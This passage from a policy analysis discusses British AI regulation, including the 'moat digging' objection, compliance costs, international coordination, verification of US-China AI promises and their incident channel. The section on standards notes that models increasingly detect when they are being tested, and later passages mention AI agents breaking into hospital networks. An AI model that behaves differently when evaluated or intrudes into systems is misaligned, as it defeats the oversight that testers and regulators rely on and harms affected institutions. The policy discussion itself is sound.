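One objection is that leading AI companies welcome regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has used the phrase "moat digging" for this. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but does not want them to become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

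Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If audits and tests cost £20 million a year, a company with revenue of £10 billion spends 0.2 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with £50 million spends 40 per cent. The usual reply is to exempt companies below a certain size, as Labour's promise about a "handful of companies" implied. That works well for start-ups that build ordinary products, but less well for a small company that removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, since doing so costs far less than training one.

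Some rules would protect the leading companies from competition more than others. Liability and whistleblower protection would mostly burden large companies, and quick incident reports cost little. But limits on irreversible release could remove open-weight models from the market, and these are among the leading companies' cheapest competitors. A regulator that imposed such limits should have to show that the particular model was dangerous, without relying on claims by a company that sells a closed one.

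### Can one country's rules do much?

The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the strongest models. Britain has some leverage because companies want to sell there, but its small market limits that leverage.

The strongest practical reason for the shared standards that the Turing wants is that they could make it more profitable for a developer to comply with a country's rules than to leave its market. Suppose, using invented figures, that Britain provides 4 per cent of a developer's revenue and its rules would cost the developer 6 per cent. The developer would do better to leave. If a group of countries that provides 25 per cent of its revenue adopted the same rules, the developer would do better to comply, provided the countries accepted each other's tests. If ten governments each required their own tests, the costs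 would rise and leaving would look attractive again.

Such a group might be possible. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. The countries whose leaders called for binding safety measures in September could together set conditions for selling AI in their markets, but they could do little about a dangerous model that an American or Chinese company used only internally.

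National rules can also be worthwhile without changing what happens abroad. If Britain made incident reporting mandatory, ministers would learn about attacks on British hospitals even if no other country did the same.

### Are the standards ready?

A safety standard needs a test that reliably separates safe models from unsafe ones. Nobody has such a test, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If Parliament wrote a pass mark into law now, companies might spend years training models to pass a test that measured the wrong thing.

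This is a good reason to avoid fixed pass marks, but not to avoid all legislation. Of the committee's ten gaps, the definition of acceptable risk and the evidence required before release depend most on good measurement. Access to models, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers hardly depend on it, and they would help researchers develop better standards. Parliament could legislate for those now and let the regulator set technical requirements later, with a duty to revise them regularly.

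In 2023, Sunak argued for waiting to legislate because testing would show what laws were needed. Three years of tests have given ministers a fair amount of evidence, including some about the tests' weaknesses.

### What rival states would have to check

Checking a company is hard even when its own government wants the checks to succeed. Checking a deal between the United States and China would be harder, because each side would have to believe that the other was keeping promises it had strong military and economic reasons to break. Some promises would be much easier to check than others.

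| Promise | What inspectors could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Chip purchases, electricity use and data-centre records | Use undeclared chips or falsify records |
| Safety tests for every powerful model | Test results, and whether the tested model is the one in use | Keep another version in secret |
| People approve each stage of AI research | Records and interviews with staff | Approve everything without reading it |
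| People make military decisions | Very little from outside | Remove the approval step with a software change |

Computing power is the most promising place to start, because large data centres are hard to hide and need a lot of electricity. But small counting errors could matter. Suppose a treaty bans any training run that needs 9 million chip-days, which is 100,000 chips running for 90 days. If a country has a million chips and inspectors miss 5 per cent of them, those 50,000 chips could complete the banned run in 180 days. If better methods halve the computing needed within a year, the same chips could do it in 90. As methods improve, inspectors would have to count more accurately or negotiators would have to lower the limit.

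Secrecy makes the other promises harder to verify. Neither government would let the other's inspectors study its best models, since an inspector might learn how to copy or attack them. Confidential interviews with engineers, which Redwood Research has proposed for checking companies, would also work badly between governments, because an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret military project could go to prison.

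Under a more realistic scheme, each country's own institute would run the same tests and share limited results. This would catch honest mistakes and careless companies, but it could not stop a government determined to cheat. That may be acceptable for an early agreement, since both governments have an interest in preventing accidents by their own companies.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December

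After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

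US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Outsiders would also find it harder to check than any other promise in the table.

The incident channel is valuable because it can work without inspections. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. Both governments would want to prevent that mistake, and a quick call could do so.

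This suggests that Trump's position is less fixed than his September posts implied, although it gives neither country a right to inspect anything. China's phrase about human control is also very close to Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", so a general statement in Manchester looks achievable. But both countries signed a general statement on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and it did not commit either to anything that would have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

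Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of both the United States and China. A good first request would be for the two countries to exchange incident reports, with a deadline and an agreed definition of an incident. This would extend their existing channel without requiring either to reveal how its models work, and other G20 members could join.
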